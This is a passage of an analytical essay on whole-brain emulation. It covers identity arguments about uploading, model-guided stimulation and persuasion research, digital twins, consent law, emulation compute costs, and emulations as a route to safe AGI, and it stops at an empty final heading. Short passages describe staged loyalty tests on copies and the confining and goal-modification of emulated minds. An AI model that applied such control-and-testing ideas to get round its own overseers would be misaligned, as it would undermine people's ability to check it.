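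Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that the preference is irrational. They assume that both procedures work perfectly and end with the same object, an artificial brain identical down to the last atom. They then connect the two through an imaginary procedure that replaces every neuron in place at the same instant:

1. Copying differs from instant replacement mainly in distance. The copy may be metres away, but even in the skull an artificial neuron sits 10 to 100 micrometres from the one it replaces. No particular distance could plausibly mark the line between survival and death.
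2. Instant replacement differs from gradual replacement only in speed. Replacing a whole brain in 100 days already means replacing 10,000 neurons a second, and no particular speed could plausibly mark the line either.

They conclude that a person survives both procedures or neither, and they favour both. One of their supporting points is weak. They add up the tiny distances for all the neurons, get hundreds or thousands of kilometres, and treat a few metres across a room as trivial by comparison. But the total isn't a distance that anything travels, just as nobody travels a kilometre when a thousand people each take a one-metre step.

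Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, objects to the second step. A car survives if mechanics replace its parts over the years, but if they replace every part at once, the result is a different car. Weber explains the difference by immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier state causes its own later state. When replacement is gradual, the old parts of the brain still carry out most of its activity at each stage, and the new ones have time to become part of the same brain. When it is instant, the new parts carry out all of that activity from the start.

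Weber illustrates this with an object of 100 parts, in which a new part counts as old after three units of time. If one part changes per unit, 97% of the working parts are old at any moment. The share falls to 85% at five parts per unit, 70% at ten, and zero if all the parts change at once. Faster replacement reduces how far the object sustains itself, so Weber can explain why a gradual change in speed might eventually make a difference. He accepts that there would be borderline cases, as there are for cars and trees.

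The three units are arbitrary, though, and it is unclear why an artificial neuron that works perfectly from the start would need time to become part of the brain. Weber's reply also matters only if survival requires one continuing piece of mental hardware. Many philosophers believe it does, but others think any reliable causal link between earlier and later mental states is enough, and a scan provides one. Wiley and Koene therefore haven't shown that it is irrational to prefer gradual replacement, and Weber hasn't shown that copying is death. The choice may never arise, because Sandberg and Bostrom expect destructive scanning to come first.

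### Reconstruction from records

Some people hope to be brought back after death without preserving their brains. *Digital Immortality* (Turchin, 2018) proposes that a future superintelligent AI could reconstruct people from the traces they leave, and advises the living to collect as many as they can. Chalmers thinks an AI with detailed video and brain images might come close to reproducing how the original brain worked. Optimists would regard a reconstructed Einstein as Einstein waking from a long coma, and pessimists as a copy.

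Chalmers suggests that people should judge such a reconstruction much as they judge an upload from a scan, which is right if the reconstruction is as complete as the upload would be. But an AI with only ordinary records would have to invent whatever they left out. Some of a reconstructed Einstein's memories would come from his letters, while others would be guesses based on what physicists of his time were like. On the psychological view, the guesses are not memories of Einstein's life, even if some happen to be correct, because nothing in his life caused them. The reconstruction might continue part of Einstein, but it could not tell which of its memories came from him.

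Sandberg remarks that an arbitrarily powerful future civilisation might find it simpler to simulate every possible past human. Einstein would be among them, but the civilisation could not pick him out from all the people almost identical to him without the information it lacked at the start.

### Three cases

The table applies the three questions to a sideload, a frozen-weights emulation and an emulation that learns, assuming both emulations come from an accurate scan of a person's brain.

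| Model | Does it behave like the person? | Does it have a mind? | Is it that person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideload | In style and on recorded facts, with errors | Little reason to think so | No on the bodily view, and very partially on the psychological view |
| Frozen-weights emulation | Perhaps for minutes or hours | Perhaps, if functionalism is true | Perhaps at the start, but it can't continue the person's life |
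| Emulation that learns | Perhaps for years, if its learning rules are right | The best candidate of the three | Yes on many psychological views, no on the bodily view |

People who build sideloads mostly don't claim that these models are uploads. *Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) describes a sideload as a distinct state of being and lists its presumed lack of consciousness as a drawback. The project's website, OpenSideloading, acknowledges that sideloads score low on "will it be me?" It also suggests that a sideload could be "more you than you" because it keeps only the most characteristic facts about a person. But a person's uncharacteristic memories are theirs too, and a model without them is closer to a caricature. A sideload could still finish someone's projects or answer letters in their style without being that person.

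A frozen-weights emulation would have the opposite strengths. It might remember the burned letter that no record mentions, but by the next day it would have forgotten being asked about it. People with severe amnesia are conscious, and nobody thinks they have died, so the lack of new memories doesn't by itself rule out a mind or survival. But people with amnesia can often still learn new skills, which a frozen emulation could not do. Chalmers's argument also applies poorly to it, because real neurons change with use and its simulated ones would not. If its operators restarted it each morning from the same scan, each day's run would continue from the person who was scanned, not from the previous day's run. A year of this would produce 365 separate day-long continuations of that person instead of one that lasted a year.

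An emulation that learns could have a continuing life, but its builders would find it hard to check because scanning destroys the original brain, leaving nobody to compare it with. They would have to rely on recordings from before the scan, sealed facts and the judgement of friends, all of which would become less useful as the emulation had new experiences. Since everyone changes, the builders would need to tell changes caused by its experiences from changes caused by errors in its learning rules. They could give two copies made from the same scan the same month of experiences, with learning rules that differed slightly but were both consistent with laboratory measurements. If the copies ended up with noticeably different personalities, the measurements would be too imprecise to show which copy, if either, had changed as the person would have.

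## Using models of people to predict and influence them

Anyone who has a model of a person or a brain can try things on the model before trying them on the real target. The procedure is much the same whether the target is a neuron, a voter or an opponent in a negotiation:

1. Fit a model to the target's past responses.
2. Run the model on many possible inputs, such as images, messages or offers.
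3. Pick the input with the best predicted response.
4. Apply it to the real target.
5. Compare the result with the prediction, and refit the model if they disagree.

Neuroscientists have carried out this procedure on single neurons and regions of the human brain, but studies of whole people have mostly tested parts of the procedure separately.

### Why the best prediction disappoints

Suppose that a charity has five letters and a model that predicts how much extra money each would bring in from one donor.

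| Letter | Real effect | Model's error | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £6 | −£1 | £5 |
| B | £4 | +£3 | £7 |
| C | £2 | +£2 | £4 |
| D | £1 | −£3 | −£2 |
| E | £2 | −£1 | £1 |

The errors average zero, so the model is not biased. The charity sends letter B, expects £7 and receives £4. A letter chosen at random would have raised £3 on average, and the best letter would have raised £6. The model's errors therefore cut the gain over a random choice from £3 to £1.

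Letter B came top partly because the model overrated it. The same thing tends to happen whenever someone picks the highest of many uncertain predictions, and it gets worse as the number of inputs grows. If the real effects and the errors are independent and both follow bell curves, the average results are:

real gain = r × m × s

predicted gain = m × s ÷ r

Here *r* is the correlation between predicted and real effects across inputs, *s* is the standard deviation of the real effects, and *m* is how many standard deviations the best input typically lies above the average. The table uses *r* = 0.5 and *s* = 1.

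| Inputs tried | m | Predicted gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5 | 1.6 |

Trying 1,000 inputs instead of 10 doubles the real gain, but the disappointment grows from 2.3 to 4.9. This is a favourable case because the model's errors are no larger for unusual inputs than for ordinary ones. A program that invents its own inputs can drift towards ones unlike anything in the training data, where the model's errors are probably larger. More searching can then make the real result worse.

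### Driving neurons with designed images

Two groups applied the procedure to the visual cortex in 2019. For *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues showed about 5,000 photographs to each of five mice while recording more than 2,000 neurons per animal. Overnight they trained a network to predict the neurons' responses. For each chosen neuron, they then adjusted a random image step by step to raise the predicted response. Over the next few days they showed the mice the finished images and recorded the same neurons again.

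| Designed image compared with | Neurons tested | Responded more to the designed image | Clearly more | Clearly less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image designed with a simpler, linear model | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best striped patch | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, cropped to match | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, uncropped | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The comparisons with photographs are the most demanding, since the researchers used the network to pick the best of 5,000 new photographs for each neuron. The designed images usually produced stronger responses than these photographs, though the difference was often too small to be sure of for a single neuron. On average, only about two in 5,000 photographs produced more than three-quarters of the designed image's response. The designed images had corners, checkerboards and curved strokes, whereas standard theory had predicted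 striped patches. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes later experiments that used the same loop to study which changes to an image leave a neuron's response unaffected.

In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) studied V4, a middle stage of the visual system, in macaque monkeys. According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, the images they designed produced about 40% more activity in the target neurons than natural images did. They also tried the harder task of exciting one neuron while keeping its neighbours quiet, and largely succeeded for most of the neurons they tested.

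The model was nearly 90% accurate at predicting responses to natural images, but only about 54% accurate for the designed ones. The designed images still worked, so a model can be useful for control even where its predictions are much less reliable.

### Driving regions of the human brain

Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues scanned five people as they read 1,000 six-word sentences (*Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, 2024). They used the internal activity of GPT-2 XL, an early language model, to predict how strongly the brain's language areas would respond to any sentence. They then searched 1.8 million existing sentences for those predicted to produce the strongest and weakest responses.

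In three new people, the 250 sentences chosen to excite these areas produced a response 85.7% stronger than ordinary sentences did, and the 250 chosen to quieten them produced one 97.5% weaker. With a different scanning procedure and four other people, the figures were 12.9% and 56.6%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how it is measured. "Turin loves me not, nor will" was one of the sentences chosen to raise the response, and "We were sitting on the couch" was one chosen to lower it. The response depended largely on how surprising and how well-formed a sentence was, and raising it does not make a person believe the sentence.

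Tuckute and colleagues also let a program rewrite sentences freely instead of choosing existing ones. In two people, the rewritten sentences raised the response by 57% but failed to lower it. The program often produced something like a list of words, which the model had never learned to handle.

*NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) guarded against this problem by scoring each designed image with a second model that the search had not used. It targeted the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. In six new people, images designed to raise amygdala activity did so compared with the neutral photographs from which the program had started, but images designed to lower it had no clear effect. Neither set did better than the best existing photographs. The images designed to raise activity mostly showed expressive faces. The researchers measured brain activity, not changes in mood.

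Both of these studies used models averaged over other people. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* (Gu, Jamison and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a personal model does better. The researchers fitted one to each of six people after a first scan, then in a second scan showed each person images designed for that person, for the other participants and for the group average. In the face-sensitive region they targeted, images designed for the person produced a somewhat higher response than images designed for others, but the difference could have been due to chance. Personalisation helped more in later face-processing areas. Effects were also larger in people whose responses the group model predicted more accurately, which fits the formula above.

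Changing a choice is harder than changing a brain response. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2025) used a model to decide where to stimulate two macaques' brains while the animals chose between two images. In the first experiment, predicted and actual shifts in choice correlated at 0.53, but the average shift was not clearly above zero. In the second, one monkey's choices shifted 0.67 standard deviations in the intended direction, but the correlation fell to 0.09. The researchers have not yet compared these results with stimulation at randomly chosen sites, so it is unclear how much the model contributed.

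All these methods need a scanner or an implant, so they can't be used to influence people covertly. EEG is much more portable. *MindPilot (2026)* describes a system that generates images in repeated rounds, guided by EEG feedback and a model that predicts the brain's response to each image.

### Testing products and policies on digital twins

Companies already sell simulated people to market researchers. Peng and colleagues report that Simile recently raised $100 million, and that another start-up, Aaru, raised money at a headline valuation of $1 billion. *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, suggests using such models to test public health messages, product launches and reactions to economic or political shocks.

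A company testing an advert usually cares about the average reaction, so it might not matter that twins are poor at telling people apart. But their averages are often wrong too. Across the 164 outcomes that Peng and colleagues measured, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.352 standard deviations on a typical outcome. A survey of *n* randomly chosen people has an expected squared error of 1/*n* in the same units, so the equivalent survey is very small:

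1 ÷ 0.352² ≈ 8 people

Adding more twins would not help much, because they tend to share the same errors. Comparing two adverts might work better, since an error that affects both equally cancels out, but comparisons can go wrong too. Toubia and colleagues' twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in the people they modelled. Peng and colleagues asked experts to forecast how the twins would perform, and the experts mostly failed, so a company can't easily tell in advance which questions the twins will answer accurately.

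Researchers can correct some of the error by questioning a smaller number of real people. But Wang and colleagues found that with small human samples, the corrected estimates were often not reliably more precise. They suspected that the twins' records contained too little information relevant to the experiments they had reconstructed, so they added a study of how American partisans think the other side sees them, where a person's party should help predict their answers. Even in that study, the twins did not reliably reduce the number of people needed.

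The most defensible commercial use of digital twins is to shortlist adverts, then test the shortlist on people. Skipping the test on people is risky because the advert with the best score is also the one whose score is most likely to be too high.

### Whether personal knowledge makes persuasion stronger

A tailored message has to beat a good message written for everybody, and a badly tailored one may do worse. Suppose that half of an audience responds to arguments about cost and the other half to arguments about fairness. A tailored message moves a person's opinion by 6 points if it suits them and by 2 if it doesn't, while a generic message that uses both arguments moves everyone by 4.5. If the persuader identifies the right type with probability *p*, tailoring wins only when:

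6p + 2(1 − p) > 4.5, so p > 62.5%

At 70% accuracy, tailoring adds 0.3 points to an effect of 4.5. Even perfect knowledge of each person's type adds only 1.5.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale? (2026)* fits this pattern. It compared donation appeals written by language models with appeals written by people, and the models' appeals did better. Personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in the second study but not in the first. Appeals personalised for the wrong kind of recipient did worse than generic ones in both studies. The researchers think personalisation worked in the second study because the writers and recipients were better matched.

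Results from other studies are also mixed. *Sensed but Not Told (2026)* cites evidence that messages tailored to a person's personality or values can work better than generic ones, but also large studies in which tailoring added little to a strong generic prompt. *LLM-Generated Ads (2025)* cites an experiment in which AI-written messages changed attitudes overall, with only modest gains from personalisation. In one much-discussed study, GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic facts about its opponent. That comparison alone doesn't show that the facts helped, because GPT-4 might have won without them.

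So far, language models seem to persuade mainly by producing good arguments cheaply, and personal data sometimes makes them slightly more persuasive. This could change with systems that know much more about a person. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models (2025)* found only one study that explicitly used personalisation, and most experiments in the field test one message on one occasion. They provide little evidence about an assistant that has months of someone's conversations and can try repeatedly to persuade them.

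People's impressions are a poor guide to whether persuasion has worked. In *Sensed but Not Told*'s experiments on charitable giving, changing a chatbot's emotional style altered trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations. In research cited by *LLM-Generated Ads*, people often failed to notice personalised adverts in a chatbot's replies. They trusted the chatbot less when it disclosed the adverts, so advertisers have a reason to avoid disclosure unless the law requires it.

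### Rehearsing against a copy

None of these experiments tests the uses people fear most, such as rehearsing a negotiation, an interrogation or blackmail against a model of the victim. Rehearsal is attractive because a negotiator can restart the model and try a thousand opening offers, each as if it were the first, whereas a real opponent remembers every offer.

Current twins look poorly suited to blackmail. The closest task researchers have measured is playing economic games, and interviews did not improve Park and colleagues' predictions there. Blackmail also depends on secrets, which a model built from ordinary records doesn't contain and may invent. A blackmailer may also get only one attempt, and so have no chance to correct the model after a failure.

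Crude models could still be profitable for anyone with many targets. If personalisation raised a fraud's success rate from 1% to 1.2%, each target would be only slightly more predictable, but a criminal who approached 10,000 people would defraud 20 more of them.

An emulation made by scanning would create a different danger, because it might remember the original person's passwords and their friends' secrets. Nobody could use it to prepare for a meeting with that person, since the scan destroys the brain, but an interrogator could question it from the same starting point as often as they liked and compare the answers. Even a frozen-weights emulation would be good enough for that.

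### Consent and the law

The team that built the model of Daniel Dennett asked for his permission first, gave him the final say over who could use the model and which of its answers they published, and labelled those answers as machine-generated (Strasser 2023, *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated Large Language Models*).

The labels were necessary because even experts on Dennett's work picked his real answer from a set of five only 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-3 is now very old, so a current imitation would probably be harder to detect.

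Strasser warns that anyone could make such "counterfeits" of people without their permission, using what those people have left on blogs, social media and online shops. The dead cannot give permission. Relatives may agree on their behalf, as Igor Kiriluk's mother in effect did by contributing her recollections, but private messages also reveal things about the people they wrote to and heard from.

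Even willing participants may not know what they are agreeing to. Researchers have downloaded the Twin-2K-500 data about 15,000 times. The participants' names are not attached, but anyone with the data can ask a twin about subjects that the participant never agreed to discuss. If a twin can be linked to a person, its answers could expose something private or, if wrong, damage that person's reputation. Stanford HAI recommends both consent and monitoring for this reason.

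Existing laws cover only parts of the problem. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of personal data, but it does not apply to the dead and exempts purely personal or household activity. The EU's AI Act bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, but it does not ban ordinary persuasion. A California law of 2024 requires consent for realistic digital replicas of dead celebrities in films and recordings, but it does not cover text-only imitations or people who were not famous.

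Copyright also offers only partial protection, because it covers a person's writings but not the facts of their life. In 2023 Strasser described the law on training models with copyrighted text as unsettled. US courts have since ruled that such training was fair use in some cases but not in another, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

### Whether a copy could be harmed

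If a model were conscious, each unpleasant trial run on it would mean doing something unpleasant to someone. Nick Bostrom (2014) calls this danger "mind crime" in *Superintelligence*. In his example, a powerful AI predicts people by simulating them in such detail that the simulations have experiences of their own. The AI might delete the simulations once it had its answer.

Theories of consciousness disagree about which models could be conscious. The worry is remote for a network that predicts the response of one brain region, or for a language model with somebody's survey answers in its prompt, but serious for a detailed emulation. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Anders Sandberg (2014) proposes that researchers assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. They would then give an emulated mouse the protections of a laboratory mouse,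 including pain relief, which should be easier to provide because they could switch off the output of its pain system.

A low probability of consciousness does not make the problem small, because copies are cheap to run. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an emulation is conscious, and an interrogator runs 1,000 distressing sessions of one day each:

0.1 × 1,000 days = 100 expected days of distress

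Erasing each session would not undo the distress, just as a patient who feels pain during an operation has still suffered even if a drug later removes the memory.

Deletion is harder to judge. Suppose an operator deletes a copy after it has run for one day, but an identical copy from the start of that day survives. On Parfit's psychological view, most of what matters continues, and the loss resembles forgetting a day. Somebody who thinks each running copy is a separate person would call the deletion a death. If no other version exists, it is a death on Parfit's view too.

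Consent given before the scan doesn't settle whether the trials are acceptable to run on a copy. The person who agreed to 1,000 trials may have expected to remember none of them, but each copy has to live through its own trial. An operator could ask each copy for its own consent, but could also restart any copy that refused and ask again in different words. Agreement obtained this way, by the same procedure of trying many inputs and keeping the best response, would hardly count as consent. A useful safeguard would be an unalterable record of every run, including the refusals.

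## Whether emulated brains could compete with other machine intelligence

Most AI researchers try to design or train a system that thinks. The builders of an emulation would not need a theory of intelligence, because they would be copying a brain that already thinks. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) compares this to porting software. A programmer who knows the language a program is written in can move it to a new machine without knowing how the program works.

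Hanson supposed that computers would match the brain's power well before anyone could program them with human-level intelligence, so emulations would arrive first. The owners of the first good emulation could then copy it and use faster hardware to speed up the copies. Emulations could transform the economy as a result, but only if each copy is cheap to run and nothing else does the same work for less.

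### Hanson's economics of copied workers

Hanson's example is an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether more copies of her exist. A lender offers to buy the hardware for a copy, which will repay the loan from its wages. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living after the repayments. She keeps agreeing while wages stay above the lowest income she would accept for a copy, and the growing supply of lawyers pushes wages down towards that level. A few people willing to do this would be enough to have this effect. Many human lawyers would lose their jobs even though the total number of lawyers had risen.

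In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson gives roughly this formula for where wages end up:

wage ≈ cost of running the hardware + training cost ÷ number of copies

The wage also includes a small premium, enough to make two good candidates compete for the work. Suppose the hardware costs $5 an hour and training one emulation in tax law costs $2 million. If 1,000 copies each work 2,000 hours, training adds $1 an hour, and the wage falls to about $6. With a million copies, training adds only a tenth of a cent an hour.

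In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson expects human wages to rise at first, because machines make the remaining human work more productive, and to fall later as machines take over most jobs. *The Age of Em* suggests that an economy of emulations might double in size every few weeks. People who owned hardware or other capital could become very rich, while people who lived on wages could not. This is partly why the 1994 essay prefers taxing emulations to banning them.

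The argument holds if copies are cheap. In a 1994 calculation, Hanson assumed that a brain model needs 10¹⁵ operations a second and would run on tiny mechanical computers, which nobody has built. On those assumptions, a seven-millimetre body could use 16 watts to run a mind about 260 times as fast as a human's. The detailed model used in recent estimates needs 14,000 times as many operations a second as Hanson assumed.

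### Shulman's teams of copies

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes further advantages of copying. An employer could save an emulation's state when it was rested, trained and concentrating well. For each short task, the employer would start a copy from that state and delete it afterwards, so no copy would work while tired. Shulman thinks this could increase output several-fold for tasks that take less than an hour. The employer could also try different teaching methods on thousands of copies, keep the best performers and delete the rest.

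This works smoothly only if the copies accept deletion. Shulman calls a group of copies that will sacrifice themselves for shared aims a superorganism. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a slightly more productive group can outbid its rivals for computers, so competition would favour such groups. They could also be unusually reliable, because managers could test copies in staged situations and keep restarting workers from a version that had passed, before their loyalties had time to change. Rival states could use mixed teams of copies to inspect each other's weapons, and a dictator could use the same method to keep a police force loyal.

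Hanson replies in *Shulman On Superorgs* that keeping shared values would make copies less productive. Copies that specialise in different jobs can't easily merge back into one mind, so a team that always restarts from a single version will innovate less and do each job worse than specialists would. Ordinary contracts could provide most of the gains from shared values. For example, an emulation could agree before being copied that the copy will stop running when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Hanson's reply is a good reason to doubt that one family of copies would take over the world, but it doesn't affect the gain from rested workers.

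Language models already have much of the advantage that copying would give emulations, because an operator can start thousands of instances from the same saved state and shut them down when the work is finished. To compete, emulations would need some other advantage or a lower price.

### What one emulation would cost to run

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the hardware for two kinds of human brain model. The simpler one uses integrate-and-fire neurons. The more detailed one uses Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with five compartments, and synapses that strengthen or weaken briefly after use. It updates every part 10,000 times for each second of brain activity. With 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the detailed model needs:

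neurons: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 3.45 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

synapses: 1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 8 × 10⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

Synapses account for 98% of the total. The model leaves out lasting memory, neuromodulators and glia, so a faithful emulation might need much more. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on how much detail matters.

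The H100, a chip that Nvidia makes for AI data centres, can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations a second on this kind of work. Its fastest circuits multiply large blocks of numbers, which suits language models but not the scattered connections of a brain. The arithmetic alone would take about 209,000 chips, but moving the data would take 9 million. Reading 16 bytes for every synapse 10,000 times a second means moving 27 exabytes a second, and each chip can move 3 terabytes a second.

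Better programming could reduce this enormously. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, estimates that an emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour and run at up to five times human speed. The estimate depends on four changes to the detailed model:

1. Update a synapse only when a spike reaches it. If a neuron fires about once a second, nearly all of the 10,000 updates change nothing. Skipping them cuts the total arithmetic by a factor of 10 to 50. The saving is not larger because the neurons themselves still need constant updating.
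2. Add lasting changes at synapses, so that the emulation can learn. This doubles the memory per synapse to 32 bytes.
3. Store the numbers less precisely, which reduces the total memory to about 3.5 petabytes.
4. Delete the weakest synapses.

After the first change, the chips have plenty of computing power, so the number needed depends on how much data each can hold. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, and the memo's author assumes it rents for $2 an hour.

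| Synapses deleted | Memory | H100s | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| About two-fifths | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| About seven-tenths | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 |

The author's central estimate of $40,000 an hour therefore assumes that an emulated brain would still work without about two-fifths of its synapses. Nobody has tested this on a detailed brain model, and in a copy of a particular person some of the weak synapses might hold memories, so $80,000 an hour is the safer figure for an upload. The cost would be higher still if the numbers that control learning needed full precision, which would raise the requirements to about 4.5 petabytes of memory and 56,000 chips.

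Other changes could lower the cost. Chips with twice the memory would halve the number of chips needed. Some of the data might also fit in slower, cheaper memory. Each node of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen has eight times as much ordinary memory as fast memory, though it is unclear whether ordinary memory is fast enough to run an emulated brain at full speed.

The speed estimate is more doubtful than the chip count. At five times human speed, the computers have 20 microseconds for each step. With 20,000 chips, each handles 4.3 million neurons, and the arithmetic takes about 11 microseconds if the chip works at its full rate. That leaves about 9 microseconds for sending spikes between chips. At ten times human speed, the arithmetic alone would take longer than the 10 microseconds available for each step.

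Real simulations run far below a chip's full rate. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 LineShine nodes. Their program sustained 24.4 quadrillion operations a second, about 1.1% of the nodes' theoretical maximum. If the memo's chips were equally inefficient, each step would take about a millisecond and the emulation would run at a tenth of human speed. Detailed neurons would probably use the chips more efficiently, because they need more arithmetic for each piece of data. But according to the Asimov Press essay, a team at Fudan University ran a human-scale model in 2024 on about 14,000 GPUs (chips of the same general kind as the H100) at only 1/120 of real speed. That model had simpler neurons, with only about 600 synapses each.

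Neither simulation emulated a particular person's brain, because both teams inferred the wiring from MRI scans, which cannot show single synapses. Feng and colleagues also saved memory by having the program regenerate synapses from a rule as needed instead of storing them. This works for a statistically typical brain, but a scanned person's synapses would have to stay in memory.

### How the price compares with people and AI

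A skilled professional costs about $200 an hour. An emulation that cost $40,000 an hour to run would cost 200 times as much for the same work if it ran at human speed, and 40 times as much if it ran at five times human speed. If Shulman's method of restarting rested copies also made the faster emulation five times as productive, the work would still cost at least eight times as much as the professional's.

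AI is also cheaper to run than an emulation. The 20,000 chips used for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading language model, if each copy used 8 to 16 chips. Larger models might need 100 chips each, but the same chips could still run 200 copies.

Simpler neurons would not close the gap. An integrate-and-fire neuron needs roughly a hundredth of the arithmetic or less, so the emulation could run faster, but the synapses would take up just as much memory. In the Asimov Press essay, Schons gives a figure of 20,000 GPUs for a human brain with the simplest possible neurons, which is also the memo's central estimate for much more complicated neurons. A mouse brain would need about 20 GPUs.

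Distillation, in which engineers train a smaller network to reproduce what a larger one does, might do much better. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith estimated that about 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain's performance at tasks, which is roughly the speed of one H100 on the work it does best. To match the professional's price, a distilled emulation would have to run on 100 chips at human speed, or 500 at five times human speed. That means shrinking the emulation by a factor of 40 to 200, which is ambitious but much less than Carlsmith's estimate would allow.

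The difficulty is checking that the smaller network still behaves like the person after months of new experience. At $40,000 an hour and five times human speed, collecting one year of the original emulation's experience as training data would cost about $70 million. Engineers could probably copy a few seconds of behaviour for much less. If distillation worked very well, the same skill would presumably make other AI cheaper too, and that AI would not need the parts of a brain that control breathing and balance.

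Hanson's wage argument therefore counts against emulations if other AI arrives first. An emulation could not earn more than the price of an AI that did the same job, and at present prices that wage would not cover the cost of its hardware. Emulations could compete only for work in which the customer wanted a human mind, or the mind of a particular person.

### Which would arrive first

In the Asimov Press essay, Schons expects an accurate emulation of a brain with under a million neurons in three to eight years. If that succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse emulation could take ten more years and the human one 20 to 50 more. The emulations would be generic brains assembled from many individuals' data, without any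 individual's memories.

Other estimates are no earlier. Researchers cited by the McGovern Institute expect that mapping the wiring of a mouse brain alone will take another 10 to 15 years. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sandberg and Bostrom put the chance of whole-brain emulation by 2064 at about 50%. Experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) pointed to the field's poor record, including the ambitious goals that Europe's Human Brain Project missed between 2013 and 2023. They thought emulations would probably come after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can, if they came at all.

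Other AI has meanwhile advanced much faster than brain emulation. By the end of 2026, AI systems can do professional software work, prove new mathematical theorems and carry out a growing share of AI research, while it is still difficult to emulate even a worm's nervous system. Hanson's assumption that writing human-level software would be harder than copying a brain was reasonable in 1994, but now looks wrong.

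AGI could speed up emulation by designing experiments and proofreading connectomes, but it could not make chemistry or cell growth much faster. Neurons for measuring the learning rules would still take months to grow, preparing a brain chemically would take weeks, and a careful team would test the whole process on mice first. The memo's author thinks the process could take about six months if everything works the first time, but could easily take more than a year. Schons also doubts that AI will shorten the work dramatically, because the work consists of dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue.

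An emulation that arrived a year or more after AGI would be competing with whatever AI had become by then.

### Emulations as trusted minds

Some people want emulations for safety rather than cheap labour. In the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on work with Shulman, Salamon argues that emulated people would be relatively well understood and would have human values from the start. They could also allow more time for safety work. If one country led the race to AGI by four years and ran emulated researchers at 1,000 times human speed, those researchers would have the equivalent of 4,000 years to work on safety.

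With the hardware described above, the benefit nearly disappears. At five times human speed, the four years become 20. *AI 2027* forecast that the world would have AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. One per cent of them could run about 20 emulations, which would do the work of 100 people, and a government could hire 100 trustworthy researchers instead.

The researchers would also have to die to be scanned, and small errors in the learning rules could leave their copies confused or mentally ill. The memo's author doubts that even a perfect copy would be more trustworthy than an AI, because engineers can inspect and test AI systems more thoroughly and because nobody knows how a person would cope with life as an emulation. This objection is weaker than the one about cost, because methods for aligning and monitoring AI are still unreliable, while people have long experience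 of judging one another's characters.

Another objection is moral. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a fictional emulation called Emma, whose makers confine her, watch her and modify her goals. These are standard AI safety proposals, but doing them to a person would be seriously wrong. The paper concludes that developers should delay creating such beings until they have resolved these problems. Shulman's loyalty tests, which involve staging situations for copies and deleting those that fail, would be hard to defend for the same reason.

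### Brains as a guide to human values

A second proposal is to study brains to learn how to give AI human values. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, point out that existing maps of mammalian brain tissue leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. AI companies train their models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, which shapes what a model does but may leave its internal goals unchanged. A map of the circuits that make people care about one another might suggest better ways to train AI.

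The memo replies that language models have already learned a great deal about human values from text, and that researchers can interview living people without killing them. Both points are true, but a system can describe human values accurately without being motivated by them, and motivation is what Marblestone and Payne hope to explain. A better reply is that their plan doesn't require emulation, because a map of the reward system, if it is useful, will be useful long before anyone can run a whole brain.

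### Making an emulation more intelligent

The most ambitious proposal is to start with an emulated person and gradually make them more intelligent, in the hope that their values survive. Salamon compares the brain to badly organised code that wasn't designed to be upgraded, and warns that edited brains could quickly become inhuman. Ordinary drugs can change someone's personality, and a large increase in intelligence would be a much bigger change.

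The plan would also require an international halt to ordinary AI development for years, even though improving ordinary AI would be the easier way to build something more capable. Otherwise, the enhanced person would arrive too late. The plan makes more sense if there is a halt, but its backers would still have to show that the person's values had not changed during the process.

### Whether the research would speed up other AI

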